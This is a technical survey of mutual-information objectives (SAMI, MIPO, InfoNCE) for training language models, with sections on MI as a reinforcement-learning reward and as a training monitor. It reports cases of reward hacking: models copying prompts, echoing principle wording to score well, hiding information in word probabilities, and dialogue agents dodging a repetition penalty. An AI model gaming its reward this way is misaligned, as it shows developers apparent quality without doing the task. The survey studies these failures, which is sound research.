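Two recent methods train language models to give responses that depend more on their prompts. SAMI, from 2024, trains a model to write responses that reveal which principles its prompt contained. MIPO, from 2026, trains a model to prefer the response it wrote for a given prompt over one it wrote for a different prompt. Neither needs human ratings, and both build on a matching task called InfoNCE.

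### InfoNCE: picking the true partner

Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced InfoNCE in 2018 for learning from unlabelled data. Applied to prompts and responses, the game uses one prompt x, one response drawn from p(y|x), and K − 1 responses to other prompts chosen at random. A function f(x,y) scores all K responses, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities of being the true partner. The loss is

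loss = −log [exp f(x, y_true) / Σⱼ exp f(x, yⱼ)]

Giving every candidate the same score costs log K. If the average loss is lower than that, responses must carry information about their prompts, and the difference is a lower bound on how much:

I(X;Y) ≥ log K − average loss

The best possible f is PMI plus any term that depends only on the prompt, because that term cancels in the softmax. In the earlier example, the question "How old are you?" made "Twenty-eight" a hundred times as probable and "I don't know" only twice as probable. If these are the only two candidates, an ideal guesser gives "Twenty-eight" a probability of 100/102, or about 98%.

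The loss can't fall below zero, so the bound can't exceed log K, however much the responses reveal about their prompts. With two candidates, the limit is 0.69 nats. *ENIGMA* (2025), which uses InfoNCE to train models on principles, mentions this limit as a practical problem. The limit affects measurement more than training, because the best f is PMI for any K of two or more.

### SAMI: scoring responses under different principles

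In *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) played this game with sets of written principles, which they call constitutions. Each constitution serves as a user context c, and they tried to raise the conditional mutual information I(Y;C|X). They had a language model write each principle along with its opposite. For dialogue, one principle asked for "detailed and insightful" responses and its opposite for "vague and ambiguous" ones. A second principle concerned harmful requests. Either principle could be replaced by its opposite, which gave four possible constitutions.

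For each query, the method picks two constitutions, c₁ and c₂. The model writes y₁ with c₁ in its prompt and y₂ with c₂. Then the model in training computes the log-probability of both responses under both constitutions. With made-up numbers, the grid might look like this:

| | Scored under c₁ | Scored under c₂ |
|---|---|---|
| y₁, written under c₁ | −40 | −42 |
| y₂, written under c₂ | −43 | −41 |

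A softmax over each row gives the probability that each constitution produced that row's response. The correct constitution gets 88% in both rows, c₁ in the first and c₂ in the second. A softmax over each column gives the probability that each response belongs to that column's constitution, and the correct responses get 95% and 73%. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these four probabilities, here 0.15, so the bound on mutual information is 0.69 − 0.15 = 0.54 nats. Training lowers the loss by raising the diagonal entries relative to the others.

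The row comparison amounts to

log p(y₁|x,c₁) − log [average of p(y₁|x,c₁) and p(y₁|x,c₂)]

The average estimates the response's probability when the constitution is unknown, so the difference estimates PMI with the query held fixed. The column comparison also assumes that both responses are equally probable overall. This is doubtful if one constitution asks for short responses and the other for long ones, because a longer response usually has a lower total probability.

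Fränken and colleagues did very little training. They ran three rounds, each starting again from the original model but using responses written by the previous round's model. For the smaller models, the last round was six weight updates, based on 768 examples.

GPT-4 then judged which of two responses better followed the desired principles, on 250 test queries per comparison. The dialogue figures below are corrected for length because the trained model's dialogue responses had grown longer.

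| Trained model and task | Writer of the principles | Win rate over its own base model | Win rate over Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, helpfulness queries | Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B, harmlessness queries | Claude 3 Opus | 77% | 57% |
| Mistral 7B, summaries | Mistral 7B Instruct | 71% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B, summaries | Claude 3 Opus | 70% | 44% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, summaries | Mistral 7B Instruct | 63% | 65% |
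| Mixtral 8x7B, summaries | Claude 3 Opus | 62% | 68% |

Fränken and colleagues highlight the 65% win rate as evidence that a weak model can write the principles for aligning a stronger one. But that win rate is against the weak model itself, which Mixtral already beat slightly more than half the time before any training. The 63% win rate over the base Mixtral model is a better measure of what training added. Principles from Claude did about as well as principles from the weak model, so the ability of the model writing them seems to matter little when the principles are as simple as asking for a short and complete summary.

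A further test used the Llama 3 70B base model and twenty more varied principles, such as writing like a pirate or relying on emojis. After training on fifteen, the model won 60% of comparisons with the base model on those fifteen and 63% on the five it had not trained on. When both models wrote some reasoning before the summary, the trained model won 68% and 67%. The training therefore taught the model something about following principles in general.

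Too much training produces gibberish, because the loss does not penalize bad text as long as it fits one constitution better than the other. Fränken and colleagues prevented this by making very few updates, and say that a KL penalty did not help in their early tests.

Even fluent responses can score well for superficial reasons. When asked for a pumpkin pie recipe, the trained model introduced its answer as "a detailed and insightful recipe" but gave nearly the same recipe as the base model. That phrase repeats the wording of the principle, so it is much more likely under that constitution than under the one that asks for vagueness. Training also rewards the model for following its principles whether or not they are ethical, and some constitutions told it to "disregard ethical and legal integrity". The harmlessness win rate comes from tests with the benign constitution, under which the trained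 model declined to explain lock-picking and suggested a locksmith.

*An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (Govande, 2024), a small follow-up from the same university, measured how well models followed principles separately from the general quality of their responses. Govande trained Llama 3.1 8B on responses from its instruction-tuned version, because the base model's own responses gave too weak a signal. When a GPT-4 judge saw the principles, the SAMI model beat a model trained with DPO in 57.5% of comparisons. Win rates for every pairing were between 49% and 51% when the judge saw only the question and the responses.

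The computation SAMI needs grows with the square of the number of constitutions, because every response needs a score under each one. *ENIGMA* found that a version with full grids of these scores took about ten times as long per training step as the reinforcement learning it accompanied. Comparing only examples already in the same batch reduced this to between 1.0 and 1.2 times.

### Direct preference optimisation

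MIPO uses DPO, a standard training method, and changes only the data. DPO learns from triples of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. It assumes that the probability of y₁ being the chosen one depends on the difference in reward,

P(y₁ chosen over y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

For any reward r and the usual KL penalty, the best attainable model is

p*(y|x) = p_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

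where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) turned this around and expressed the reward through the model:

r(x,y) = β log [p(y|x)/p_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is practically impossible to compute, but it is the same for both responses and cancels in the difference. With y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one, the loss is

−log σ(β log [p(y_c|x)/p_ref(y_c|x)] − β log [p(y_r|x)/p_ref(y_r|x)])

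Training can minimise this loss directly, without generating new responses. The model starts out equal to the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and it gives each response a 50% chance of being the chosen one. With β = 0.1, the chosen response must gain 22 nats of log-probability relative to the rejected one to reach 90%.

### MIPO: rejecting the response to another prompt

Nam, Li and Jaques (2026), in *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance*, replaced human choices with pairs built without anyone judging whether the chosen response is good. The chosen response is the model's answer to the real prompt, and the rejected response is its answer to some other prompt x′.

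It is easy to show what reward such pairs imply. Suppose y₁ and y₂ arrive in random order, one drawn from p_ref(y|x) and the other from p_ref(y), the average over prompts. By Bayes' rule, the probability that y₁ is the response to x is

p_ref(y₁|x) p_ref(y₂) / [p_ref(y₁|x) p_ref(y₂) + p_ref(y₂|x) p_ref(y₁)]

Dividing top and bottom by p_ref(y₁) p_ref(y₂) turns this into

σ(PMI(x;y₁) − PMI(x;y₂))

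This is the form DPO assumes, with PMI under the reference model as the reward. DPO's loss is lowest when the model's predicted probabilities match the true ones, so a sufficiently flexible model trained on unlimited pairs would learn that reward. Nam and colleagues reach the same result through InfoNCE, whose loss for two candidates is the DPO loss.

For personalisation, the prompt consists of a question x and a user context c. A request to explain random variables, for example, might come from someone with a doctorate in mathematics or from a seventh grader. The model generates the chosen response y from the question with the right context, and the rejected response from the same question with either no context or another user's context. The ideal reward is then log p_ref(y|x,c) − log p_ref(y|x). Nam and colleagues treat the two kinds of rejected response as samples from the same distribution,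 but a model's prediction without a context may differ from its average prediction across contexts, just as its prediction from an empty prompt differs from its average over prompts. A third option, reshuffling, uses the chosen response to one prompt as the rejected response to another, which takes less compute because the model doesn't have to generate separate rejected responses.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Counterfactual DPO* (2024) had already built DPO pairs by generating responses with and without a style instruction. It then trained the model on the prompt without the instruction, so that the style became the default. MIPO keeps the context in the prompt, so the model learns to respond to the context it is given.

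Some methods with names similar to MIPO's have different aims. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses the mutual information between a response and its preference label. In *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025) derive a "mutual information DPO" that penalises mutual information between prompt and response. They replace the reference model in the KL penalty with the best prediction that ignores the prompt, and the average divergence from that prediction is I(X;Y). Responses then depend on the prompt only as far as the reward outweighs the penalty, whereas MIPO encourages that dependence.

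### The ideal result is guidance over whole responses

Putting PMI into the formula for the best attainable model gives

p*(y|x) ∝ p_ref(y|x) exp(PMI(x;y)/β) = p_ref(y|x)^(1+1/β) / p_ref(y)^(1/β)

This is the target of classifier-free guidance, p(y|x)^γ / p(y)^(γ−1), with γ = 1 + 1/β. The corresponding penalty weight is λ = 1/(1+β). The link was derived for an ideally trained model, not measured in a real one.

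The ideal model reweights whole responses, unlike guided decoding. In the earlier example, it would open with "I'm" more often than "Dunno" because "twenty-eight" follows "I'm".

Nam and colleagues write their objective without β, which is equivalent to setting β = 1 and gives a guidance strength of 2. Their experiments used β = 0.1, for which the formula gives a strength of 11. At that strength, the probability of "Dunno" would fall from one half to about one in three billion. If real training came anywhere near this ideal, it would almost eliminate honest but uninformative answers.

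Chen, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Guidance-Free AR Visual Generation via Condition Contrastive Alignment*, proved the same link for image generators that work token by token. They fine-tuned such models on pictures paired with their own labels and with shuffled ones. One model's FID, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures, fell from 19.1 to 3.4. This roughly matched the result with guidance, using half as much computation per picture. Variety also fell, as it does with guidance. The share of real pictures that the model's outputs covered dropped from 0.67 to 0.52.

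### Why real training may fall short

To reach the ideal, the model must learn the size of each difference in PMI, but it can classify an easy pair correctly without learning that. Suppose the question is "How old are you?" and the rejected response is a recipe for pasta, with a PMI 50 nats lower than the right response's. At β = 0.1, the ideal model would separate the two by 500 nats more than the reference model does. When the added separation is only 50 nats, the model already gives the right response a 99.3% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.007, so more training on this pair changes the model little.

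Such pairs also teach the model little about choosing between "Twenty-eight" and "I don't know", since both fit the question much better than a recipe does. Training directly lowers the probability of a stock reply only when that reply is the rejected response. With unlimited data this would happen in the right proportion, but a few thousand pairs may include too few cases.

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call the general difficulty the density-chasm problem. When two distributions are far apart, a classifier can tell their samples apart almost perfectly and still estimate the ratio of their probabilities badly. They saw this whenever the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats. In a simple test with one parameter, 10,000 samples were not enough for a good estimate, and exponentially more samples reduced the error only linearly. Their remedy is a chain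 of intermediate distributions, each hard to distinguish from the next.

MIPO's results fit this explanation. On one personalisation benchmark, Qwen2.5 1.5B had a win rate of 39% before training. Training with reshuffled responses, which answered a different question, raised it only to 41%. Using responses to the same question with another user's context raised it to 56%, and using responses without any context raised it to 75%. These last two comparisons also match the objective better, because only the context differs.

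DPO adds another risk because its loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so the chosen response can lose probability as long as the rejected one loses more. When Chen and colleagues applied DPO to their matched and mismatched pictures, the matched ones steadily lost probability and one model's FID worsened from 19.0 to 61.7. Their own loss separately raises the probability of matched pairs and lowers that of mismatched pairs. Even with this loss, β didn't have the effect the derivation predicts. They set it to 0.02, equivalent to a guidance strength of 51, but illustrated the similarity to guidance with a strength of 4. In practice they controlled the effect with the weight on mismatched pairs.

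Hur, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *SCALE* that an image model that imitated guidance perfectly would also inherit its faults. Their alternative contrasts a model's predictions on real pictures with its predictions on pictures it generated, and does better than training that copies guidance.

### Results on personalisation

Nam and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on three datasets. Two of the datasets, Community Alignment and PRISM, contain real people's choices between responses, from which GPT-4o inferred a description of each user's preferences. The third, Multifaceted Bench, has synthetic preferences. A larger model from the same family compared how well each response and a reference response fitted the user. The reference was the response a real user had chosen or, on Multifaceted Bench, one from GPT-4o. The table shows win rates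 averaged over the three datasets.

| Method | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context in the prompt, no training | 76.6 | 79.4 | 47.3 | 62.9 | 69.0 |
| MIPO | 89.3 | 89.5 | 71.2 | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| SAMI | 89.1 | 89.8 | 66.1 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| Reward for MI under the model in training | 78.6 | 78.6 | 36.3 | 63.3 | 68.6 |
| Reward from a model judge | 73.6 | 86.9 | 34.5 | 65.5 | 73.4 |
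| Judge's reward plus MI | 77.7 | 82.9 | 37.1 | 66.1 | 76.3 |

MIPO clearly helped the four smaller models. The 51% gain reported in the abstract for Qwen 1.5B is relative, and equals 24 percentage points. Qwen 7B gained 3.0, 0.5 and 3.6 points on the three datasets, or six, one and three more successes out of 200, 194 and 84 test cases. Qwen 7B had only one training run, while the smaller models had three.

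On Qwen 7B, combining the judge's reward with MI beat MIPO on all three datasets. The combination had an advantage because the judge's instructions were nearly the same in training and in the final evaluation. The judge in training was a frozen copy of the model being trained, which explains why the method did so badly at the smallest sizes. On Community Alignment, Llama 1B gave most responses the lowest score whether or not people had preferred them.

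MIPO's figures come from whichever of its three kinds of rejected response scored best for each model and dataset. This selection inflates its results only slightly. For the four smaller models, always using the kind that leaves out the context would have lowered the averages by less than a point. But MIPO's lead over SAMI is also small, except on Qwen 1.5B.

Rewarding MI measured under the model being trained did worse than MIPO for every model and dataset. Nam and colleagues suspect that a model can raise this reward by changing its own probabilities without improving what it writes, whereas a response's PMI under a frozen reference model is fixed. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because it also replaced DPO with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains on newly generated responses. SAMI also measures MI under the model being trained and did about as well as MIPO,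 so a reward that changes with the model isn't always harmful.

To test whether any contrast would do, the researchers used random strings of letters and digits as rejected responses on Multifaceted Bench.

| Rejected response | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 79.8 | 83.3 | 39.3 | 63.1 |
| Random characters | 79.8 | 90.5 | 34.5 | 64.3 |
| One response with another user's context | 89.7 | 94.8 | 56.0 | 70.6 |
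| Ten such responses | 94.1 | 92.2 | 58.3 | 78.6 |

Using random strings as the rejected responses worked less well than using real ones for every model, so their content matters. But Llama 3B still gained 7 points with random strings, compared with 11 with one real rejected response. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses also gained 7. Using ten rejected responses instead of one helped three of the four models. Nam and colleagues attribute this to a tighter bound on mutual information, but it could also be due to the extra training on ten times as many pairs.

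The largest test used Llama 3.3 70B on Multifaceted Bench. Four judges, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, compared the trained model's responses with the untrained model's when both were given the same context. They preferred the trained model's in 54% to 62% of comparisons. The benchmark has only 84 test prompts, so the 54% result is close to what chance could produce, although all four judges favored the trained model.

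All of these scores come from model judges that knew the user's preferences and scored how well the response fit them. Nam and colleagues report that the judges in their main experiments agreed with people's choices about 92% of the time, but this counts ties as agreement, so a judge that gave every response the same score would reach 100%. On cases from Community Alignment, Qwen 14B gave the response people had chosen a higher score only 63% of the time. Qwen 3B reached 100% agreement while scoring the chosen response higher only 6% of the time. The judges also gave no credit for disagreeing with a user when that would have been the better answer.

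Training made responses more varied, as measured by how many word sequences they share. The overlap fell from 0.310 to 0.256 for Qwen 1.5B but only from 0.310 to 0.309 for Qwen 7B, and most of the improvement came from Multifaceted Bench. Nam and colleagues attribute this to responses differing more between users, which does not necessarily make repeated responses to the same user more varied.

### Results on mathematics and multiple choice

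Nam and colleagues also tried MIPO on school-level word problems (GSM8K and SVAMP) and multiple-choice science questions (the easy and hard parts of ARC). These are average percentages of correct answers over the four tests:

| Training | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 74.7 | 72.6 | 86.6 | 91.7 |
| Fine-tuning on its own responses | 35.5 | 71.3 | 66.9 | 85.4 | 91.5 |
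| MIPO | 45.3 | 76.1 | 75.2 | 87.9 | 92.2 |
| Reward for correct answers | 47.5 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 81.4 | 90.4 |

Only the smallest model improved a lot. The others each gained 0.5 to 2.6 points on average, and some individual scores fell slightly. The GSM8K test had 200 problems, so each problem was worth half a point.

The figures for the four smaller models all come from reshuffling, so picking the best method afterward did not inflate them. But Llama 1B's gain depends heavily on reshuffling. Its average was only 40.1 with fresh responses to random prompts, which are closer to the theory. One of the four scores in that average is identical to another and may be a misprint.

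On four of the five models, MIPO did better than rewarding correct answers, but this comparison is weak. Rewarding Qwen 3B for correct answers lowered its GSM8K score from 84.5% to 69.8%, which suggests that the reinforcement learning was badly tuned.

### How accuracy can rise when nobody checks the answers

Extra practice on the model's own solutions can't explain the gains. With reshuffling, both methods used exactly the same responses, and ordinary fine-tuning on them lowered the average for every model. Each response in the reshuffled data appears once as chosen and once as rejected, so its general style and format cancel out, and only its match with the prompt distinguishes the two cases.

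*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) offers a more promising explanation. It found that preference training can improve a model even when the chosen responses are weak, because the model learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. Here, the rejected solutions were written for other word problems, so they were nearly always wrong. Llama 1B solved only 22% of the GSM8K problems before training, so most of its chosen solutions were probably wrong too, but they were right far more often than the rejected ones. The pairs therefore contain some information about correctness, although nobody added it deliberately.

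They may also teach a small model to focus on the question. Each word problem came after the same eight worked examples. Without that focus, the model might use numbers from an example or leave out a condition, and its solution would fit many other problems about as well. As with LEDOM's reranking, PMI would penalize such solutions but not arithmetic slips.

On multiple-choice questions, MIPO could help by removing a bias towards certain letters. Suppose a model gives A an average probability of 0.4 across all questions and B an average of 0.2, but on one question it gives A 0.45 and B 0.40. That question barely raises the probability of A but doubles that of B. At β = 0.1, the ideal model would favour B by about 280 to 1. This improves accuracy if the preference for A was only a bias.

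If the model has no such habit, p(y) is the same for every letter, and the ideal result is p_ref(y|x)^(1+1/β). The model then becomes more confident in the answers it already rated most likely. Nam and colleagues found that training reduced the entropy of the models' answers on ARC, including when the answers were correct. More confidence raises the accuracy of sampled answers when the model's most likely answer is usually right, but lowering the temperature would do the same without training.

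The only other test on mathematics gave a less favourable result. Govande trained Mistral 7B with SAMI on pairs of responses written under the principles "think step by step" and "answer concisely". Its GSM8K accuracy rose by 1.1 points with one attempt per problem and by 3.9 points with ten. Fine-tuning on only the step-by-step responses raised accuracy by 3.2 and 10.1 points, and adding SAMI afterwards did not improve accuracy with one attempt. Fine-tuning helped more than SAMI here, perhaps because Govande had filtered the examples for length and completeness, whereas Nam and colleagues fine-tuned on whatever their models produced.

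## Mutual information in reinforcement learning, as a reward and as a monitor

SAMI and MIPO learn from responses the model wrote before each round of training. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new responses while it trains, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This gives the model far more chances to find text that scores well for the wrong reason. If the score is PMI, the easiest way to do this is to copy the prompt.

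### Why copying the prompt scores highest

PMI equals log p(x|y) − log p(x). No probability exceeds one, so log p(x|y) is at most zero, and therefore

PMI(x; y) ≤ −log p(x)

A response reaches this limit when it identifies the prompt with certainty. In the earlier example, one prompt in 1,000 was "How old are you?", so the limit is log 1,000, or 6.91. "Twenty-eight" scores only 4.61, because it leaves some doubt about the prompt. "You're asking how old I am" leaves practically no doubt, so it scores close to 6.91 even though it doesn't answer the question.

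Longer prompts widen the gap. Suppose a user's message has 50 tokens with an average log-probability of −3, so the limit is 150 nats. A good answer might reveal the topic and a few details, worth perhaps 50 nats, while a copy of the message gets all 150.

Adding an answer after the copy doesn't change the score. Once the opening of a response has identified the prompt with certainty, p(x|y) can't rise any further, so the reward is the same whether the copy is followed by a right answer, a wrong answer, or nothing.

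Conditional mutual information removes part of this problem. If the contrast condition keeps the question and omits only the user context, repeating the question adds almost nothing to the reward, because the repetition is about equally likely in both conditions. Repeating the context still raises the reward, so a response that opens with "Since you're a vegetarian nurse who likes short answers" scores well whatever comes next.

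### Dialogue models trained on the reward

The year after the first reranking experiments, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, turned mutual information into a training reward. They scored each response by

log p(y|x) / (length of y) + log p(x|y) / (length of x)

Two pretrained models, separate from the one in training, supplied these probabilities. Apart from the division by length, this is the MMI-bidi score with λ = 1/2. The first term gives some protection against copying, since repeating a speaker's line back to them is usually an unlikely reply.

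They then let two copies of the model talk to each other for up to five turns and trained on a weighted sum of three rewards. The mutual information score had a weight of one half, and the other two rewards had a weight of one quarter each. One favored responses that were unlikely to draw one of eight listed dull replies, such as "I have no idea". The other favored turns that differed in meaning from the same speaker's previous turn.

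The trained model's simulated conversations lasted 4.48 turns on average before they became dull or repetitive, compared with 3.40 turns for reranking candidates by mutual information alone and 2.68 with neither method. This measure favours the trained model, because a conversation counted as dull when a speaker used one of eight listed phrases, and the reward used a similar list. Human judgments are better evidence. Judges preferred the trained model's five-turn conversations in 72% of comparisons and the reranked ones in 12%. The gap was much smaller for single responses, where they preferred the trained model's in 40% and the reranked ones in 36%.

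Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from planning ahead, and little from training on mutual information instead of reranking by it. The model had learned to end its turns with a question. Asked "What's your full name?", it replied "What's yours?", which keeps a conversation going but tells the other person nothing. It also avoided the penalty on repetition, which compared only consecutive turns by the same speaker. In one simulated conversation, the speakers kept alternating between asking each other's name and age, so neither repeated their own previous turn. Li and colleagues concluded that a hand-written reward can't cover everything that matters in a conversation, and that rewards from people would be better.

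Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*, gave the training reward a firmer mathematical basis. Nobody can compute the true p(x|y) for a model in training, but any backward model q(x|y) gives a lower bound:

I(X;Y) ≥ H(X) + average of log q(x|y)

The bound holds because q predicts prompts no better on average than the true p(x|y) does. H(X) doesn't depend on the model, so raising the average of log q(x|y) raises the bound. They combined this reward with an adversarial one. A second network, the discriminator, learned to tell human responses from generated ones, and the model earned reward for making that hard.

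The gain over reranking was very small. Seven judges compared responses to each of 600 prompts. They found the best version of the trained model more informative than reranking in 51.6% of judgements and more relevant in 49.7%. Training that version took about 3.5 times as much computation as training the ordinary model. Adding mutual information to the adversarial reward also did little for variety, raising distinct-2 only from 0.199 to 0.205. Some of the specific responses made no sense. For example, one version of the model answered "Why would he throw a lighter at you?" with "Though he didn't use a potato."

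The same approach failed a year later, when Zhang and colleagues trained DialoGPT using the probability of the prompt under a backward model as the reward. The reward on validation data rose steadily, but the model ended up repeating the user's message.

Zhang and colleagues hadn't seen this with older network designs, and they suspected that the greater power of the transformer, the design used in DialoGPT and today's language models, caused it. The details of the two systems support a more specific explanation. The 2018 model compressed each prompt into a list of 100 numbers before writing, which makes word-for-word copying hard, whereas a transformer can look back at every token of the prompt. The 2018 model was also trained with the adversarial reward, which should penalise a copied message because people rarely reply that way.

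The same kind of backward score had worked well for choosing among 16 sampled responses. Choosing the best of 16 can multiply the probability of any response by at most 16, so a model that repeats the prompt once in 10,000 samples would do so at most once in 625 after reranking. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from a model that previous updates have already shifted towards copying the prompt.

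### Subtler copying, and what prevents it

A model can reveal its prompt without repeating it in full, by restating the question in new words or by adding distinctive words from the prompt to an otherwise generic response. In a mild case, SAMI's model called its pumpkin pie recipe "detailed and insightful", repeating the words of the principle.

Information can even travel outside the visible text. In *Learning to Encode Text as Human-Readable Summaries using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), one network writes a summary and another reconstructs the original from it. When the second network received the first network's word probabilities instead of its chosen words, the first network learned to store the original text in those probabilities, which made it hard to sample meaningful sentences from them. The remedy was to pass on only the chosen words.

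Researchers have tried four main remedies. One is to compute the reward under a fixed reference model, so that the model being trained can't raise its score just by changing its own probabilities, as Nam and colleagues suspected theirs had done. This doesn't prevent copying. DialoGPT's backward model was pretrained, but it can still easily predict the prompt from a response that copies it.

A KL penalty can prevent copying if the reference model rarely copies, but it may have to be very strong. In the 50-token example, copying earns 100 nats more than a good answer. With penalty strength β, the optimal model gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(PMI/β), which multiplies the odds of copying over a good answer by e^(100/β). If the reference model copies once in a million responses, those odds start at about e^-13.8, so copying becomes more likely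 than a good answer when β is below 100/13.8, or about 7.2. At that strength, a PMI advantage of 5 nats only doubles a specific answer's odds over a stock reply, so a penalty strong enough to stop copying can also remove most of the intended effect.

Adding a second reward for quality addresses the problem more directly. The 2016 dialogue model used the forward probability for this, and the 2018 dialogue model used a discriminator. This approach works only as well as the second reward measures quality, and a model can learn to fool a discriminator too.

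The last remedy is to penalise overlap. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) deals with a related kind of copying, in which a model's reasoning contains the answer it is supposed to lead to. Before computing the reward, the method deletes reasoning sentences that copy the answer. A sentence counts as copying if it shares four consecutive words with the answer, or if it shares three and also covers a substantial part of the answer. The method then subtracts a penalty equal to the fraction of sentences that contain cues to the answer. A response with no reasoning sentences gets the full penalty of 1.

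Rules of this kind can miss a paraphrase. "You'd like to know my age" shares almost no words with "How old are you?" but reveals the question as surely as a copy would. The rules can also penalize copying that the user wants. *Refine and Imitate* (2020), on chatbots that ask for donations to charity, treats a sentence as repetitive if its overlap with an earlier one reaches 0.5, unless the user has asked to hear something again, such as how to donate.

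Translation shows that a reward for recovering the prompt can work when the task itself limits copying. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (Attia and Fikri, 2026) trained a model to translate English sentences into another language and back. The reward was the similarity between the original sentence and the round-trip translation, and training included a KL penalty. In principle, a model could earn a high reward by leaving the English almost unchanged or by inventing a private code.

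To check for this, Attia and Fikri compared the outward translations with human ones, which they had not used in training. For the smaller of two models, the average score over six languages rose from 33.5 to 36.5 out of 100. The log-probability of the translations under separate models of each language also rose for five languages, and fell very slightly for Bhojpuri. Neither check was part of the reward, so copying or a private code would not easily explain the gains.

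### Testing whether reasoning depends on its prompt

Mutual information can also serve as such a check. Wang and colleagues, who named template collapse, used it to monitor the training of agents, which are models that act over several turns. Their agents solved puzzles, answered questions and shopped on a simulated website, writing out reasoning before acting. Developers often monitor such training by the entropy of the reasoning, which can stay high even when the reasoning no longer depends on the prompt.

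Their test uses text that training already produces. It computes the log-probability of each piece of reasoning in a batch under every prompt in that batch, then counts how often the prompt the reasoning was written for gives the highest value. If reasoning has stopped depending on the prompt, that prompt ranks first only by chance, which is 1.56% of the time with 64 prompts and 12.5% with eight, the number used in most of their runs. The test needs no second model, but the number of scores grows with the square of the number of prompts.

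A finer version of the test averages the PMI per token:

[log p(y|x) − log (average of p(y|x′) over all prompts x′ in the batch)] / (length of y)

Here y is the reasoning, and the contrast condition is all the prompts, including the reasoning's own. Before division by length, the result can't exceed the log of the number of prompts, as with InfoNCE.

During training, mutual information fell before the agents' success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, a version of the PMI measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with final performance, while the correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14. The +0.39 correlation is moderate, and part of it may come from the choice of runs, which differed in how strongly Wang and colleagues filtered the training prompts. This filtering raised both mutual information and performance.

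Individual runs on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, show how far the measure can mislead. Each row gives results for a different rule for choosing training prompts. "Own prompt identified" is the matching test result when the success rate peaked. A run counts as collapsed if its success rate ever fell below 1%.

| Prompts chosen by | Peak success | Own prompt identified | Entropy | Collapsed? |
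|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 17% | 54% | 2.76 | yes |
| Variation in reward | 38% | 84% | 1.64 | no |
| Variation in reward, different cut-off | 45% | 36% | 3.01 | no |
| Length of response | 16% | 91% | 1.65 | yes |

The first two rows fit the theory. But the most successful run in the table had the least prompt-specific reasoning, and the run with the most prompt-specific reasoning did worst and collapsed. A model can describe its particular puzzle in detail and still make bad moves.

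### Why reasoning stops depending on the prompt

Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to weak reward signals. An agent attempts each prompt several times, and training favours the attempts that earned more than the average for that prompt. If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed equally well, there is nothing to favour. The KL penalty and a bonus for entropy still change the model, and they apply to every prompt alike. The part of the update that comes from the task is at most a constant times the square root of the variance in reward:

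size of task update ≤ C × √Var(reward | prompt)

Measurements agreed with this. When the researchers sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance, the task part of the update grew from each group to the next, while the part from the penalties stayed flat. They then trained four agents, each on a different quarter of the prompts, ranked by reward variance. From the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%, and the measure of mutual information fell steadily from 0.95 to 0.73.

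These results show that the agent learns little from low-variance prompts, but they don't show that the KL penalty erases dependence on the prompt. The reference model's own reasoning depends on the prompt, so an agent held close to it should keep much of that dependence. The entropy bonus is a more likely cause, because it rewards unpredictable text whether or not the text relates to the prompt.

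The proposed remedy is to train only on prompts with a strong signal. At each step, the method ranks prompts by reward variance and keeps the top ones that together account for 90% of the total variance. With a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised peak success from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice. It made almost no difference on two sets of math problems, where success was already above 92%. Average success rose for every model and training algorithm tested, and each training step took 26% to 41% less time because the update used fewer prompts.

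The size of the gain is uncertain. Across the paper's several Sokoban comparisons with the same size of model, the improvement is about 3 points in one and 20 in another. Filtering also sometimes hurts. In one FrozenLake experiment, all prompts had similar variance, so the filter threw away useful data and success fell by 5 points. When chance largely decides the outcome of each move, high variance no longer indicates a useful prompt, and the benefit disappears.

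### A reward and a monitor face different pressures

Mutual information remains useful as a check because the filter selects prompts by variation in task reward instead. An agent that copied the puzzle into its reasoning would pass the matching test almost perfectly, so training would encourage copying if mutual information were the reward. Using it only as a monitor creates no such incentive, so a sudden fall is a credible warning. High values are weaker evidence, as the response-length run shows.

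*PromptNCE* likewise proposes PMI for evaluation, not for training. This gives only partial protection, because a developer who tries many settings and keeps the run with the highest mutual information also selects for copying, though much more weakly than reinforcement learning would.

### Rewards for a hidden strategy label

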